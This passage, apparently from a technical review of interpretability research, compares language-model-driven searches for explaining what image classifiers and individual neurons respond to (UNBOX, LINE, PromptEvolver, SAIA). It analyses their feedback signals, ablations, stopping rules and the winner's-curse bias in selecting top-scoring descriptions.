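Logarithms are a standard choice in numerical searches. Maus, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models*, used the negative log-probability from an ImageNet classifier as the loss when they searched for texts that make an image generator draw a given class. They used a numerical optimiser and no language model, so their work doesn't show whether log-probabilities would improve UNBOX. Nobody seems to have tested log-probability as the feedback in a loop like this one.

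Giving the language model scores on a log scale might work poorly. With one render per description, a very small probability may easily vary fifteenfold between two pictures of the same chair. The log scale would show the language model this variation, which is invisible on the ordinary scale, and the model might spend its early steps refining descriptions of chairs.

The other reason is that the target's probability again depends on the rival classes, which matters most when that probability is tiny. Suppose the classifier is 99.9% sure of a clear picture of a mug, and the next picture shows a blurred mug for which it is only 50% sure. The other classes shared 0.001 before and now share 0.5. If their proportions haven't changed, each has gone up 500-fold, including the target, dog sled. A search on log-probabilities could therefore begin by making its pictures more ambiguous, which would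 raise the score quickly without making them look more like a dog sled.

An auditor who receives the full list of probabilities could guard against this by dividing the target's probability by the total probability of all classes except the winner. That ratio stays the same in the mug example, but it would rise if snow moved the dog sled class ahead of the other losing classes. The log of the ratio, averaged over a few renders, seems a better signal for the early search than the probability or its log. The ratio would stop being useful once the target became the winner, but by then the probability works well enough.

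### Too sensitive once the score rises

A fixed tolerance of 0.0001 causes the opposite problem at higher scores. When a description's images score between 0.2 and 0.8, two images generated from the same text will almost never have scores within 0.0001 of each other. The program will therefore nearly always report "up" or "down", and the language model will generate reasons why the last edit helped or hurt when the difference came from the random seed.

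A lucky picture can also distort the trend for a while. If a seventh description in the example scores 0.60 by chance, the average rises to about 0.30. If the descriptions after it all score 0.20, the program reports the first of them as "down", even though 0.20 is far better than any score in the first six steps. The gap between the average and 0.20 then halves at each step, and with a tolerance this small, the state remains "down" for about ten steps although the score hasn't changed. Under its instructions, the Feedback Agent treats a worsening loss as a reason to explore, so the search may abandon a good description.

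The long-term record keeps the 0.60 description and its best words whatever happens to the trend, so the Feedback Agent can come back to them. The record also keeps any description that scored well only by chance.

### How much the critique contributes

The trend phrase shows the language model whether the scores are improving, but not which part of the description to change. *The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers* (Nie, Kolobov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes directional feedback, which implies what to do next, from non-directional feedback, which identifies what matters but not which way to change it. "This coffee is too hot for me" is directional, while a complaint that the temperature isn't quite right is non-directional. A bare score gives neither kind of information. UNBOX's trend phrase is like a bare score but less precise, and the Feedback Agent's job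 is to turn it into directional feedback.

There is some evidence that a language model can do this. Nie and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 search for the lowest point of four mathematical functions without seeing the formulas. The models had ten attempts per run. In one version, they received only the results of their earlier attempts. In another, they also received the gradient, which gives the true direction of improvement. In a third, the same model was called separately to suggest how to change the input, based on the earlier attempts and results. These suggestions helped less than the gradient but much more than no suggestions.

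UNBOX's Feedback Agent has a harder task. Nie and colleagues' functions had two inputs, and the models received the exact result of each attempt. A scene description has no such list of inputs, and the Feedback Agent receives "up", "flat" or "down" instead of exact results. When Nie and colleagues moved from functions to prompts for writing poems, they also made their program keep a new prompt only if it scored at least as well as the old one. UNBOX has no such check. The check would be unreliable with one render per description, but a few extra renders for the comparison might be a good use of computing time.

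The name "backward-pass agent" suggests a closer resemblance to gradients than the evidence supports. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, reasoned that if written criticism worked like a gradient, criticism based on wrong answers should mislead the search. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to improve prompts for graduate-level science questions, puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with invented operators. In some runs they replaced the correct answers in the training examples with wrong ones, for instance by adding a random whole number between −10 and 10 to the arithmetic answers.

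The resulting prompts were not significantly worse on any of the three tasks. Removing the answers hurt performance on the lying puzzles but not on the other two tasks. With 30 runs per setting, the main comparisons had about a 79% chance of detecting a large effect, so they could have missed a moderate one. Melcer and colleagues think the criticism mostly led to general advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping answers short enough to fit the limit, which helps whether or not the examples are right.

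Their result probably doesn't carry over fully to UNBOX. General advice about photography can't turn a description of a chair into one of a dog sled, so false scores should do more harm here. But the result raises the question of how much of UNBOX's success comes from the critiques. A language model that ignored the trend and kept proposing varied scenes would still sometimes propose something relevant. The long-term record would keep that description, because the record depends on real scores, and later descriptions would build on it.

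One could find out by sending the Feedback Agent a random phrase from the lookup table at each step and leaving the rest of the loop unchanged. If the final words were just as good, the trend would not be helping, and UNBOX would amount to guessing while keeping a record of the guesses. Carnemolla and colleagues report no such control.

It's also unclear whether UNBOX needs two separate calls. Melcer and colleagues compared the full chain of criticism with a single request for a better prompt. The chain did better on the lying puzzles when each new prompt automatically replaced the last, as it does in UNBOX. They found no significant difference in any other comparison.

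### The ablation

Carnemolla and colleagues tested the intensity signal and the long-term record by switching them off on ten classes. They scored the final words separately on how well the words matched the class name, keywords from captions of training images, and the validation images.

| Long-term record | Intensity | Match to class name | Match to training captions | Match to images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
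| off | off | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| off | on | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| on | on | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

Without the intensity and the long-term record, the search relies on the trend and, apparently, the short-term record. Adding the intensity doubles the match to the captions and barely changes the other two measures. Also adding the long-term record improves all three measures and more than doubles the match to images.

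The table has no row for the long-term record without the intensity, so it can't separate their effects. If the record alone also reached about 0.90, the full method wouldn't need the intensity, whereas a score of only 0.60 would mean that the two parts depend on each other. Carnemolla and colleagues conclude that the intensity helps by reducing oscillation and that the record supplies the long-range structure. Both are plausible, but the experiment measured the quality of the final words, not oscillation.

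The gain from the long-term record is also hard to interpret, because the record both guides the search and supplies UNBOX's final answer, which is its five best words. If switching the record off meant that the final words came from somewhere else, such as the last description, some of the gain may come from choosing better words at the end. Even a poorly guided search might improve a lot if all its words were tested and the best five kept. A cleaner comparison would keep the list but hide it from the language model. The account of the ablation does not make clear whether this was done.

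Ten classes is also a small sample. The first two measures are exact tenths, as they would be if each class either matched or didn't. If so, the improvement from 0.30 to 0.60 means that three more classes matched. On the full set of 30 classes, the complete method scored 0.64 for the match to class names on ResNet50, with a standard deviation of 0.09 over three runs, so these ten may have been easier than most. If the classes vary independently, the standard deviation for ten would be about 0.16. The drop from 0.42 to 0.40 in the match to images is almost certainly noise. The long-term record's gain of 0.40 in the match to class names is probably real, since the other two measures also rise, but repeated runs would make the evidence much more convincing.

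## Proposing new concepts from a ranked list of tested ones

In each round, LINE gives its language model a list of concepts with their scores, and the model proposes one new concept. LINE's instructions include an example in which "soccer ball", "ladybug", "dice" and "dalmatian" all score above 0.8, while "hammer" and "envelope" score about 0.2. The high scorers all have black spots on a contrasting background, so the right proposal is "polka dots". A single comparison, such as a ladybug scoring higher than a leaf, would be unlikely to suggest this concept.

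### How LINE builds the list

A search for one neuron has the following steps:

1. The program runs 50 labelled validation photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes through the network. It ranks the class names by how strongly their photographs activate the neuron.
2. It puts the five best names and five random ones on the scoreboard, and scores all ten again using generated pictures.
3. The language model reads the scoreboard and a list of forbidden concepts, then proposes a new concept of one to three words.
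4. The text-to-image model draws the concept five times, and the mean activation goes on the scoreboard.
5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 for ten rounds in total.
6. The language model reads the three best concepts and proposes a label that generalises them. The program scores this label like any other.
7. The highest-scoring concept on the scoreboard becomes the neuron's label.

Zaigrajew and colleagues start from class names because the search would converge slowly if all the first scores were zero or equal. They add the random names to encourage exploration. Scoring all ten names again in step 2 makes them comparable with later concepts, which have only generated pictures.

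The language model is Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. Its proposal must relate to the highest-scoring concepts and should generalise, unify or creatively combine them. Before it answers, it has to name three candidates, check them against a forbidden list of its own earlier proposals, and pick one. It also chooses its words with some randomness, because it tended to repeat concepts when it always took the most likely word.

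UNBOX tells its language model to try something completely different when the score stops rising, but LINE has no similar instruction. Every proposal in LINE has to build on the highest-ranked concepts in the list, so the five random names are the main source of variety, and they only help if one of them scores well.

### From "pool table" to "weightlifting"

The published trace for the "weightlifting" neuron shows how this works. The neuron belongs to a ResNet50 trained on Places365 scene photographs. Its starting list began with "pool table" at 0.88, "dumbbell" at 0.72, "barbell" at 0.62 and "parallel bars" at 0.35, and ended with "chocolate sauce" at 0.06. The table gives the proposals that followed, with the language model's reasons shortened.

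| Round | Proposal | Score | What the language model thought the top concepts shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | parallel bars | 0.35 | exercise or sports equipment |
| 2 | flat surface | 0.11 | flat surfaces and straight edges |
| 3 | weightlifting | 1.46 | the use of weights |
| 4 | bar | 0.10 | heavy objects with a long handle or bar |
| 5 | weighted axis | 0.16 | a central axis with weights attached |
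| 6 | iron | 0.23 | the material |
| 7 | heavy bar | 0.18 | heavy objects with long, straight shapes |
| 8 | dumbbell | 0.72 | strength-training equipment |
| 9 | barbell | 0.62 | long, thin objects, often with a handle |
| 10 | weight bar | 0.64 | lifting heavy, long objects |
| Summary | table-based exercise | 0.66 | physical activity with a table |

In round 3 the language model returned to the idea of a flat surface, noted that the phrase was forbidden, and proposed weights as the common feature instead. The reasoning was poor, since a pool table has no weights, but the proposal scored far higher than anything else on the list. The forbidden list helped by forcing the model to look for a second explanation.

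Three of the ten rounds added no information because the language model proposed "parallel bars", "dumbbell" and "barbell", which were already on the starting list and got the same scores again. The forbidden list didn't block them because it covers only the language model's own earlier proposals. The program could easily check each proposal against the whole scoreboard and ask for another if it found a match.

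In rounds 4 to 7, the language model proposed parts and properties of weightlifting, none of which scored above 0.23. The neuron may not respond to them, or the pictures may not have shown them. A text-to-image model may draw "bar" as a place that serves drinks and "iron" as something for pressing shirts. The language model receives only the low score, which doesn't indicate that the prompt should have been "steel bar".

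A larger gap in the search is that none of the proposed concepts is a place, although the network was trained to recognise places. "Weightlifting" may have done better than "barbell" because its pictures show a whole gym. Pool tables might have scored well because they tend to be in recreation rooms. "Gym" and "games room" would have been good concepts to test, but LINE's instructions don't specify what kind of network the neuron comes from.

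Zaigrajew and colleagues point out another problem, that the search narrowed to weightlifting and left the neuron's other possible features underexplored. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. If this neuron responds separately to pool tables and weights, a single label will miss one of them. The scoreboard still records both, and the researchers recommend that auditors report the whole scoreboard. When they joined each neuron's three best concepts with "and", the correlation with activations on real photographs rose from 0.047 to 0.072, so the second and third concepts seem to add some information.

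### The summary step

For the summary, the language model is supposed to find a broader concept behind the best results. It is instructed to identify what the high-scoring concepts have that the lower-scoring ones lack, but LINE gives it only the three highest, so it has no real low scorers to compare them with.

This caused a clear mistake in the trace. The three highest-scoring concepts on the scoreboard were "weightlifting", "pool table" and, in third place, "dumbbell". The language model treated "dumbbell" as the low scorer, noted that it lacked a table, and concluded that the neuron responded to exercise with a table. The concepts that did score low, such as "pier" and "chocolate sauce", weren't shown.

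Zaigrajew and colleagues say that "table-based exercise" captures the broader abstraction the neuron has learned. That seems overstated, since the concept scored less than half as much as "weightlifting" and rests on a misreading of the list. Giving the language model the full list of concepts and scores would probably produce better summaries with almost no extra computation.

A good summary may also score badly because it is hard to draw. For neuron 1364 of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, the best concepts were "peacock" at 3.32 and "bottlecap" at 3.03, but the summary, "iridescence", scored only 0.88. Either the neuron responds to something else the two objects have in common, or it does respond to iridescence and the generated pictures didn't show it in the right form. Comparing the scores for "an iridescent beetle" and "a matt beetle", then doing the same with cars and vases, would help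 show which explanation is right. Such prompts just fit LINE's three-word limit, but the summary step makes only one attempt.

### Differences from UNBOX

| | UNBOX | LINE |
|---|---|---|
| Output that the search reads | probability of one class | activation of one neuron |
| Starting point | "a picture of a random object" | ten ImageNet class names, five of them chosen with photographs |
| Feedback to the language model | a phrase about the trend, with records of the best and most recent attempts | the tested concepts with their scores |
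| Text it writes | a revision of the last description, up to 20 words | a new concept of one to three words |
| Language model | gpt-oss:120b, called twice per step | Llama 3.1 8B, called once per round |
| Length of the search | up to 1,000 steps | ten rounds and a summary |

A bad proposal does less damage in LINE than in UNBOX, because every round of LINE starts from the whole list. After "bar" scored 0.10, the next proposal could still build on "weightlifting". In UNBOX, the language model has to revise the bad description, although the long-term record can help it recover.

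UNBOX's longer descriptions can express combinations. If a classifier recognises a dog sled only when an image contains both dogs and snow, UNBOX can test "huskies running through deep snow", while LINE would have to find a short phrase that implies both. LINE's short concepts, however, make it clearer which word led to a high score.

LINE has a large advantage because it starts with photographs. The language model supplies the winning label for only about a quarter of neurons, and the other labels come straight from the starting list. UNBOX works without photographs, which makes its task much harder, so LINE's short search isn't evidence that a ranked list works better than a trend.

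Researchers could compare the two kinds of feedback by replacing UNBOX's trend phrase with a scoreboard while keeping its usual classifier, image generator and number of renders. Neither group reports such a test. Trying a larger language model in LINE would also be useful, since the repeated proposals and the misread summary look like errors a small model would make. Zaigrajew and colleagues varied the text-to-image model, the number of rounds and the size of the starting list, but not the language model.

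### If LINE used a class probability

Zaigrajew and colleagues tested LINE only on neurons inside networks, so we can only infer how it would perform with class probabilities. At least three things would probably change.

The starting list would often contain the answer. If the target were the dog sled output of an ImageNet classifier, photographs of dog sleds would almost certainly get the highest mean probability, so "dog sled" would enter the scoreboard before the language model had proposed anything. That would be enough for an auditor who only wanted to identify the output, but one looking for misleading cues could put "dog sled", "sled" and "husky" on the forbidden list so that the search would have to test other concepts, such as snow and trees. This use of the forbidden list seems promising, and it would also suit an auditor who knows the class name from the beginning.

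If no photographs were available, the program could generate one picture for each of the 1,000 class names and rank the names by probability. This would take as many pictures as UNBOX's 1,000 steps, not counting the pictures for UNBOX's single-word tests. The search might also work with a shorter list. When Zaigrajew and colleagues cut LINE's starting vocabulary to a random tenth, its AUC fell by at most 0.06, though the mean activation difference fell by between 21% and 34%. LINE still used photographs to rank the remaining names, so this doesn't show how well it would work without them.

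Class probabilities would also be harder to read as scores. The starting concepts in the weightlifting trace ranged from 0.06 to 0.88, so even the weaker ones formed a meaningful order. Most unrelated concepts would have class probabilities below 0.005 and appear as 0.00 if the program rounded to two decimal places. Several good concepts might all appear as 0.99. Log-odds would keep these differences visible.

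The third change would affect LINE's tendency to generalise. ImageNet has separate classes for barbells and dumbbells. Suppose the target is "dumbbell", and a picture of someone lifting weights shows both objects, giving each class a raw number of 8. If the other classes are negligible, the probability for "dumbbell" is 0.50. A picture of a dumbbell alone might give the two classes raw numbers of 8 and 4, for a probability of 0.98. The raw number for "dumbbell" is the same in both pictures, but the broader concept, lifting weights, scores much lower because it also fits the barbell class.

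LINE's instructions encourage this kind of broad concept. That makes sense for a neuron, because its activation isn't shared with other neurons the way probability is shared among classes. For a class probability, the instructions should probably tell the language model to identify what distinguishes the best concepts from similar ones that scored badly, and the scoreboard should include some of those low-scoring concepts.

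### Keeping a population of descriptions

Evolutionary methods also keep many candidates, but they use the scores to decide which ones survive and reproduce. *PromptEvolver* (Buchnick, Shamsian and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to prompt inversion, finding a text that makes a text-to-image model reproduce a given picture. It uses a vision-language model, which takes both text and images as input.

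The vision-language model first writes ten prompts of about 50 words for the target picture. The text-to-image model draws each prompt three times, and the prompt's score is the average similarity between these pictures and the target. Over five generations, the program then does the following:

1. It draws two prompts at random and keeps the better one as a parent, then finds a second parent in the same way.
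2. The vision-language model combines the parents into a new prompt. It keeps what they agree on and settles disagreements by looking at the target picture. This step is called crossover.
3. With a probability of 0.1, the model also makes one to three further changes, called a mutation.
4. Once there are ten new prompts, the program scores them and keeps the best ten of the twenty old and new ones.

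Because the draws are random, weaker prompts can also become parents. In a population of ten, the best prompt has about a 20% chance of becoming a given parent, and the fifth-best about an 11% chance. LINE's language model, by comparison, has to relate every proposal to the highest-scoring concepts.

Buchnick and colleagues compared this evolutionary search with a simpler method that also tests 60 prompts, but has the same vision-language model write them all at once and then picks the best. When CLIP similarity was used both to guide the search and to measure the results, the evolutionary search did better on 455 of 500 pictures. Its advantage was smaller when people judged the reconstructions, with 54.5% of 956 comparisons in its favor. When CLIP guided the search, its average score on another similarity measure, DreamSim, was slightly lower than the simpler method's on all five datasets,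 so some of the improvement was specific to the score that guided the search.

The same comparison would help to show how much the feedback contributes in LINE and UNBOX, but neither group reports one.

PromptEvolver's vision-language model can compare prompts with the target image. If one parent prompt puts a dog on the left and the other puts it on the right, the model can check which is correct. A classifier audit has no target image, so the language model would have to combine two descriptions by guesswork and rely on the classifier's scores to show whether the combination was any good.

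### Starting from random words

*Evolving Interpretable Visual Classifiers with Large Language Models*, by Chiquier, Mall and Vondrick, builds a classifier out of short phrases, such as "hairy" or "tendrils", and uses CLIP to score how well each phrase fits an image. A language model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, has to find phrases that distinguish the classes without being given the images or the class names.

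LLM-Mutate keeps a population of phrase sets, samples several of them, and sorts these from worst to best by their error on labelled training images. For each class, the language model reads that class's phrases in this order and writes new ones. The program substitutes the new phrases into the sampled sets, tests the results, and adds the best one to the population.

The first phrases for one shrub, the greenleaf manzanita, had little to do with the plant and came from a general pool that included "a boom for lifting vehicles". Later sets described its leaves, berries and bark. Chiquier and colleagues report that their classifiers outperformed the alternatives by 18.4% on average across five small groups of similar species.

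This is encouraging evidence that a language model can make progress from an almost random start by reading ranked attempts, but the conditions were much easier than UNBOX's. The scores were less noisy because each came from many labelled photographs. CLIP also gives a usable similarity even for phrases that fit badly, whereas an ImageNet classifier might give all the early descriptions probabilities close to zero.

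Chiquier and colleagues also wanted to find the common features of a class first, because a search that began by telling similar species apart could discard features they all share and pick up unrelated phrases from noise. They therefore searched first for phrases that separate each class from all the others, including unrelated ones outside its group, and then for phrases that tell the similar species apart. An auditor with a full list of probabilities could do something similar by first adding up the probabilities of all the dog classes, then searching for what distinguishes one breed.

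A phrase can also succeed without describing the object literally. The phrases for lichens included "elephant hide" and "twigs covered in hoar frost", which were useful for telling the lichens apart but would mislead a reader who took them as literal descriptions of the photographs.

### What a population could add to a classifier search

The main benefit of crossover would probably be combining cues from separate lines of search. For example, "huskies on a beach" might score 0.02 for the dog sled class and "a sled in a garage" 0.03. Crossover could combine them directly into "huskies pulling a sled". Nobody appears to have tested this with a black-box classifier, and UNBOX's record of good words already offers some of the same benefit.

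A population could also preserve several different explanations, but keeping only the highest scorers won't ensure this. In the weightlifting example, ten variants of "weightlifting" that all scored above 0.88 would push "pool table" out of a population of ten. The program would have to reserve places for concepts that differ in meaning, for instance by grouping similar texts and keeping the best from each group. This would be particularly useful to an auditor looking for shortcuts, because a shortcut may score slightly lower than the object itself.

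Noise is a greater danger when good candidates survive for many rounds. PromptEvolver stores each prompt's score and reuses it, so a prompt that got three lucky pictures keeps its inflated score until higher-scoring prompts replace it. A classifier search could instead draw three new pictures of every survivor in each generation and average all its results. A description from the first population that lasted through five generations would then have been tested on 18 pictures, while poor descriptions would have used only three. Most of the extra pictures would go to the descriptions that might end up as the explanation.

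## When to stop and which descriptions to keep

The longer a search runs, the higher its best score tends to be, even if the language model has stopped making progress, because each new picture is another chance to score high by luck. An explanation's value therefore depends partly on when the search stops and which descriptions it keeps.

UNBOX stops when the classifier has picked the target class for ten pictures in a row, or after 1,000 steps. LINE always runs for ten rounds. SAIA, an agent that can edit pictures as well as generate them, stops when its conclusion passes a test on new pictures.

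### Ten pictures in a row

To see how demanding UNBOX's rule is, suppose that every picture has the same chance q of getting the target label. Let E_k be the average number of pictures it takes to get k hits in a row. The search first needs k − 1 hits in a row, then draws one more picture. If that picture misses, which happens with probability 1 − q, the count starts again from zero:

$$E_k = E_{k-1} + 1 + (1-q)E_k$$

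Solving for E_k gives (E_{k−1} + 1)/q. Starting from E₀ = 0 and applying this ten times gives

$$E_{10} = \frac{1/q^{10} - 1}{1-q}$$

| Chance of a hit per picture | Average wait for ten in a row | Chance of finishing within 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19 | over 99% |
| 0.7 | 115 | over 99% |
| 0.6 | 411 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 2,046 | 39% |
| 0.4 | about 15,900 | 6% |

With a thousand classes, a description whose images get the target label half the time is a very good clue, but a search that found only such descriptions would usually run to its limit. Carnemolla and colleagues don't report how many of their searches did so. That number would be useful because the program returns its best words whether or not the search reached its limit, and for a class like the howler monkey those words may mean little.

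In practice q changes from step to step, since UNBOX draws each picture from a new description. The ten pictures may still be similar to ten renders of one description, because the program tends to prompt for tiny adjustments once the score is above 0.01. If so, a run of hits shows that the result holds under small changes in wording as well as new seeds.

However, the run tests whole descriptions, while UNBOX returns single words and ranks each one on a single picture. "Huskies pulling a sled through snow" might produce ten hits in a row, and "pulling" might then make the final list because its one picture happened to score well.

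A search can also reach a class reliably without finding everything that triggers it. Ten pictures of huskies pulling sleds would end the search for the dog sled class, even if the classifier would also accept an empty snowy trail. The better the language model is at guessing the class, the sooner the search stops and the fewer other cues it tests. An auditor looking for shortcuts could forbid the words found so far and run the search again. If several runs kept returning the same cues, that would be some evidence of good coverage, though they would all miss any cue that the language model never proposes.

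The rule is much less informative for a classifier with two classes, which has to choose one of them for every picture. Suppose a classifier separates landbirds from waterbirds and labels 90% of plain bird pictures as landbirds. A search for the landbird class that starts from "a picture of a bird" would stop after about 19 pictures on average, even if the language model never changed the description. Carnemolla and colleagues don't mention a different stopping rule for their bias tests. With two classes, it would be better to measure the starting description's score over several pictures and stop only when new descriptions score clearly higher. If the starting description gets the target label 90% of the time, the comparison should use log-odds, because the hit rate has little room to rise.

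### A fixed number of rounds

LINE's rule is simpler, and it makes the amount of computation in a search predictable. To see whether ten rounds were enough, Zaigrajew and colleagues ran LINE for 20 rounds on 100 random neurons from a ResNet18 and a ResNet50. The best activation rose quickly until round 5 or 6, then steadily until round 15, and very little after that, so a ten-round search stops while it is still making steady gains. The summary step still supplied about 4% of the final labels.

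The best score so far can never fall, and it would rise quickly and then flatten even if the language model ignored the scoreboard and proposed concepts of random quality. If the scores of those proposals followed a normal distribution, the best of 5 would be on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 10 would be 1.54, the best of 15 would be 1.74 and the best of 20 would be 1.87. Random proposals would therefore gain about half as much between rounds 10 and 15 as between rounds 5 and 10, whereas LINE's best score rose almost linearly from round 5 to round 15. This is weak evidence that the scoreboard helps, and a run with random proposals would settle the question.

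It is also unclear how much the extra rounds improve the explanation. The CoSy benchmark generates its own images, so it partly checks whether LINE's gains came from images that happened to activate the neuron strongly. The mean activation difference rose from 3.01 with the best label on the starting list to 3.71 with the full search, and more than half of that gain remained when LINE searched with FLUX.1-dev instead. So the search does find concepts that activate the neurons more strongly.

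On real photographs, the best label on the starting list had a slightly higher correlation than the label from the full search in three of the six combinations of network and training data. Zaigrajew and colleagues think this is because their score rewards strong activation, which is only weakly related to the correlation. If that is right, a longer search could keep raising the score without making the label describe the neuron better.

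A fixed limit also gives every neuron the same number of rounds. One search may find its best concept in round 2 and gain nothing from the other eight rounds, while another is still improving when it ends. A common alternative is to stop after a set number of rounds without improvement. If that number were five, the "weightlifting" search would have stopped after round 8 with the same label. But some searches would stop just before finding a better concept, so the number would need testing on neurons like the ones in the 20-round experiment.

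### Testing the conclusion on new pictures

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, use a stopping rule that depends on what the search has concluded. Their agent, SAIA, is given the name of the class and looks for attributes that raise or lower its score, which for a vase might include flowers. SAIA runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that also accepts images. It can generate and edit pictures, score them with the classifier, and retrieve the highest-scoring real photographs. SAIA has access to much more than UNBOX does, but its stopping rule needs only generated pictures and their scores.

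When SAIA reaches a conclusion, it tests the conclusion as follows:

1. A separate call to a language model writes ten prompts for pictures that should score high. Each contains the object and the attribute, such as a vase with flowers.
2. The same call writes ten prompts for pictures that should score low, which contain the object without the attribute.
3. A text-to-image model draws all 20 pictures, and the classifier scores them.
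4. If the mean scores of the two groups differ by more than a threshold, which Li and colleagues set empirically, SAIA stops and returns the conclusion.
5. Otherwise, it studies the pictures and scores, along with the ten real photographs that score highest, and begins another round of experiments.

SAIA usually stops after two to four rounds. If no conclusion has passed after ten rounds, it returns the one that best matched the classifier's behaviour.

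In one example, SAIA concluded that a classifier recognised teddy bears by their educational settings. In the test pictures, bears that a child was playing with scored highest, so SAIA looked into that instead. UNBOX's rule would have missed the mistake if the classifier had correctly labelled ten pictures in a row of teddy bears in classrooms. SAIA's test can catch it because both groups of pictures contain the object, so a large difference in scores has to come from something else in the pictures.

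The test is still fairly noisy. If a single picture's score has a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between two means of ten pictures has a standard error of about 0.09. The agent also gets several attempts. If each wrong conclusion had a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten would pass is about 40%. Repeating the test on 20 new pictures after a conclusion first passes would reduce that risk considerably.

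The right threshold is also hard to know in advance. SAIA concluded that YOLOv8, an object detector, relied on bikers being shown from behind or at an angle. The mean scores with and without this attribute were 0.35 and 0.32 on generated pictures, and 0.18 and 0.03 on real photographs. Requiring a difference of at least 0.05 on the generated pictures would have meant rejecting a conclusion that the real photographs support.

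A biased text-to-image model can also delay stopping. Li and colleagues built a tie detector that relied on the wearer being a man, then varied how often prompts for "a person" became prompts for "a man". SAIA found the right answer at every setting, but it needed more rounds when the generator mostly drew men. One likely reason is that men also appeared in pictures meant to show the classifier's response to other people, which made the difference harder to see. A generator that made all the pictures with the attribute brighter or simpler would be a worse problem than a delay, because SAIA could then accept a wrong conclusion.

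### When half an answer passes

SAIA's test is better at catching a wrong conclusion than an incomplete one. Li and colleagues built ten detectors that each relied on two attributes. Five gave a high score only if both attributes were present, such as a wooden bench on a beach, and SAIA identified both attributes in four of them. The other five gave a high score if either attribute was present, and SAIA identified both in only one.

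The way the test works explains the difference. Suppose SAIA concludes that a detector relies on wooden benches. If the detector needs both wood and a beach, wooden benches in parks will score low, and the test will show that something is missing. If either attribute is enough, all the wooden benches will score high and most of the others will score low, unless some happen to be on a beach, so the half-right conclusion will pass.

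Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA probably did badly on the second group because it stopped once it had found one attribute. Their detailed results support this only in part. SAIA failed on four detectors, finding one attribute for one of them and neither attribute for the other three. Li and colleagues also describe a more basic problem, that the agent sometimes picked out a related feature instead. For the detector that accepted wooden benches or beach settings, it settled on traditional park benches in natural settings. A stricter stopping rule might have helped with that mistake but would not have been enough to find both attributes.

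UNBOX would benefit from a test like SAIA's. If "snow" appeared among the final words for the dog sled class, the program could draw ten dog sleds on snow and ten on grass, then ten snowy scenes and ten grassy scenes, all without sleds. The first comparison would show whether snow raises the classifier's dog sled score when a sled is present, and the second whether it does so when there is no sled. This would add only 40 pictures to a search of up to 1,000 steps.

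### Why the winners look better than they are

Choosing the highest-scoring descriptions introduces its own bias. Each score depends partly on luck, and the top descriptions are likely to have had more of it than the rest, so their scores tend to overstate their quality. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

For K equally good candidates with normally distributed noise, the average height of the best score above the true value depends only on K. It is 1.03 standard deviations for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16 and about 3.24 for 1,000. Real candidates also differ in quality, which reduces the bias. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that covers this case. If s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality, e that of the noise, and κ_K the figure for K equally good candidates, then with independent noise their formula reduces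 to

$$\text{average overstatement} = \kappa_K \, \frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}$$

With 1,000 candidates, the best score is too high by 3.24e if all the candidates are equally good, by about 2.3e if their quality varies as much as the noise, and by about 1.0e if it varies three times as much. This overestimate is therefore largest when a search has many similar candidates, as it does after a long series of small edits.

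Hu and Tang measured the effect in a related loop, in which small language models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving maths problems. A program kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of test items. With 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on 600 items not used for selection. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. These loops used the same test items in every round, so the figures don't apply directly to UNBOX. However, UNBOX has even less evidence for each word because it draws only one picture.

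LINE should be less affected by this because it compares at most 21 concepts and averages five pictures for each. If all the concepts were equally good, the winner's score would be too high by about 0.84 standard deviations of a single picture's activation, roughly a quarter of the figure for 1,000 candidates with one picture each. LINE also rescores its starting concepts, so luck in the photographs doesn't carry over to the scoreboard.

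Class probabilities can't exceed 1, so the normal model fits UNBOX only loosely. A more realistic example uses the erratic description from earlier, whose renders score 0.90 in 30% of cases and 0.01 otherwise. Suppose UNBOX tests 20 words that behave like this, plus one steady word that always scores 0.80, using one picture per word. The erratic words average only 0.277, so the steady word is much better. But on average six of the erratic words will score 0.90, and there is a 76% chance that at least five will, in which case they fill all five places and the steady word is dropped.

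The bias may be stronger for words that come up repeatedly in the search. Carnemolla and colleagues don't say whether the program generates new images each time a word is repeated. If it does and keeps the best result, an erratic word that appears in five descriptions has an 83% chance of scoring 0.90 at least once.

### Scoring the finalists again

The simplest remedy is to draw new pictures of the finalists and ignore their earlier scores. In the example with 21 words, five new pictures of each would take 105 pictures. To beat the steady word, an erratic word would have to score 0.90 on all five, and the probability of that is 0.24%. The steady word would almost certainly come first, and five erratic words would have virtually no chance of pushing it out again.

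Rescoring has to include more than the five words that UNBOX would return. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of the same bias in randomised experiments, distinguishes between how far the winner's estimate is from its own true mean and how far it is from the best true mean. Rescoring only the top five would correct their reported scores, but it could not return the steady word to the list. Rescoring 20 to 50 finalists would be safer. But a good word whose first picture scored badly by chance may never become a finalist, so it would help to generate more than one picture for promising words during the search.

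Choosing the description with the highest score on the second set of pictures also inflates that score, so a smaller winner's curse remains. An auditor who wants to report a score should therefore use one set of new pictures to choose the description and another to score it. Hu and Tang found that 64 unused test items were enough to remove the average bias from a reported improvement, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. Zrnic and Fithian's *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) gives a statistical correction that also works for the top few candidates. It would be useful if new pictures were hard to get, but here it is easier to generate more.

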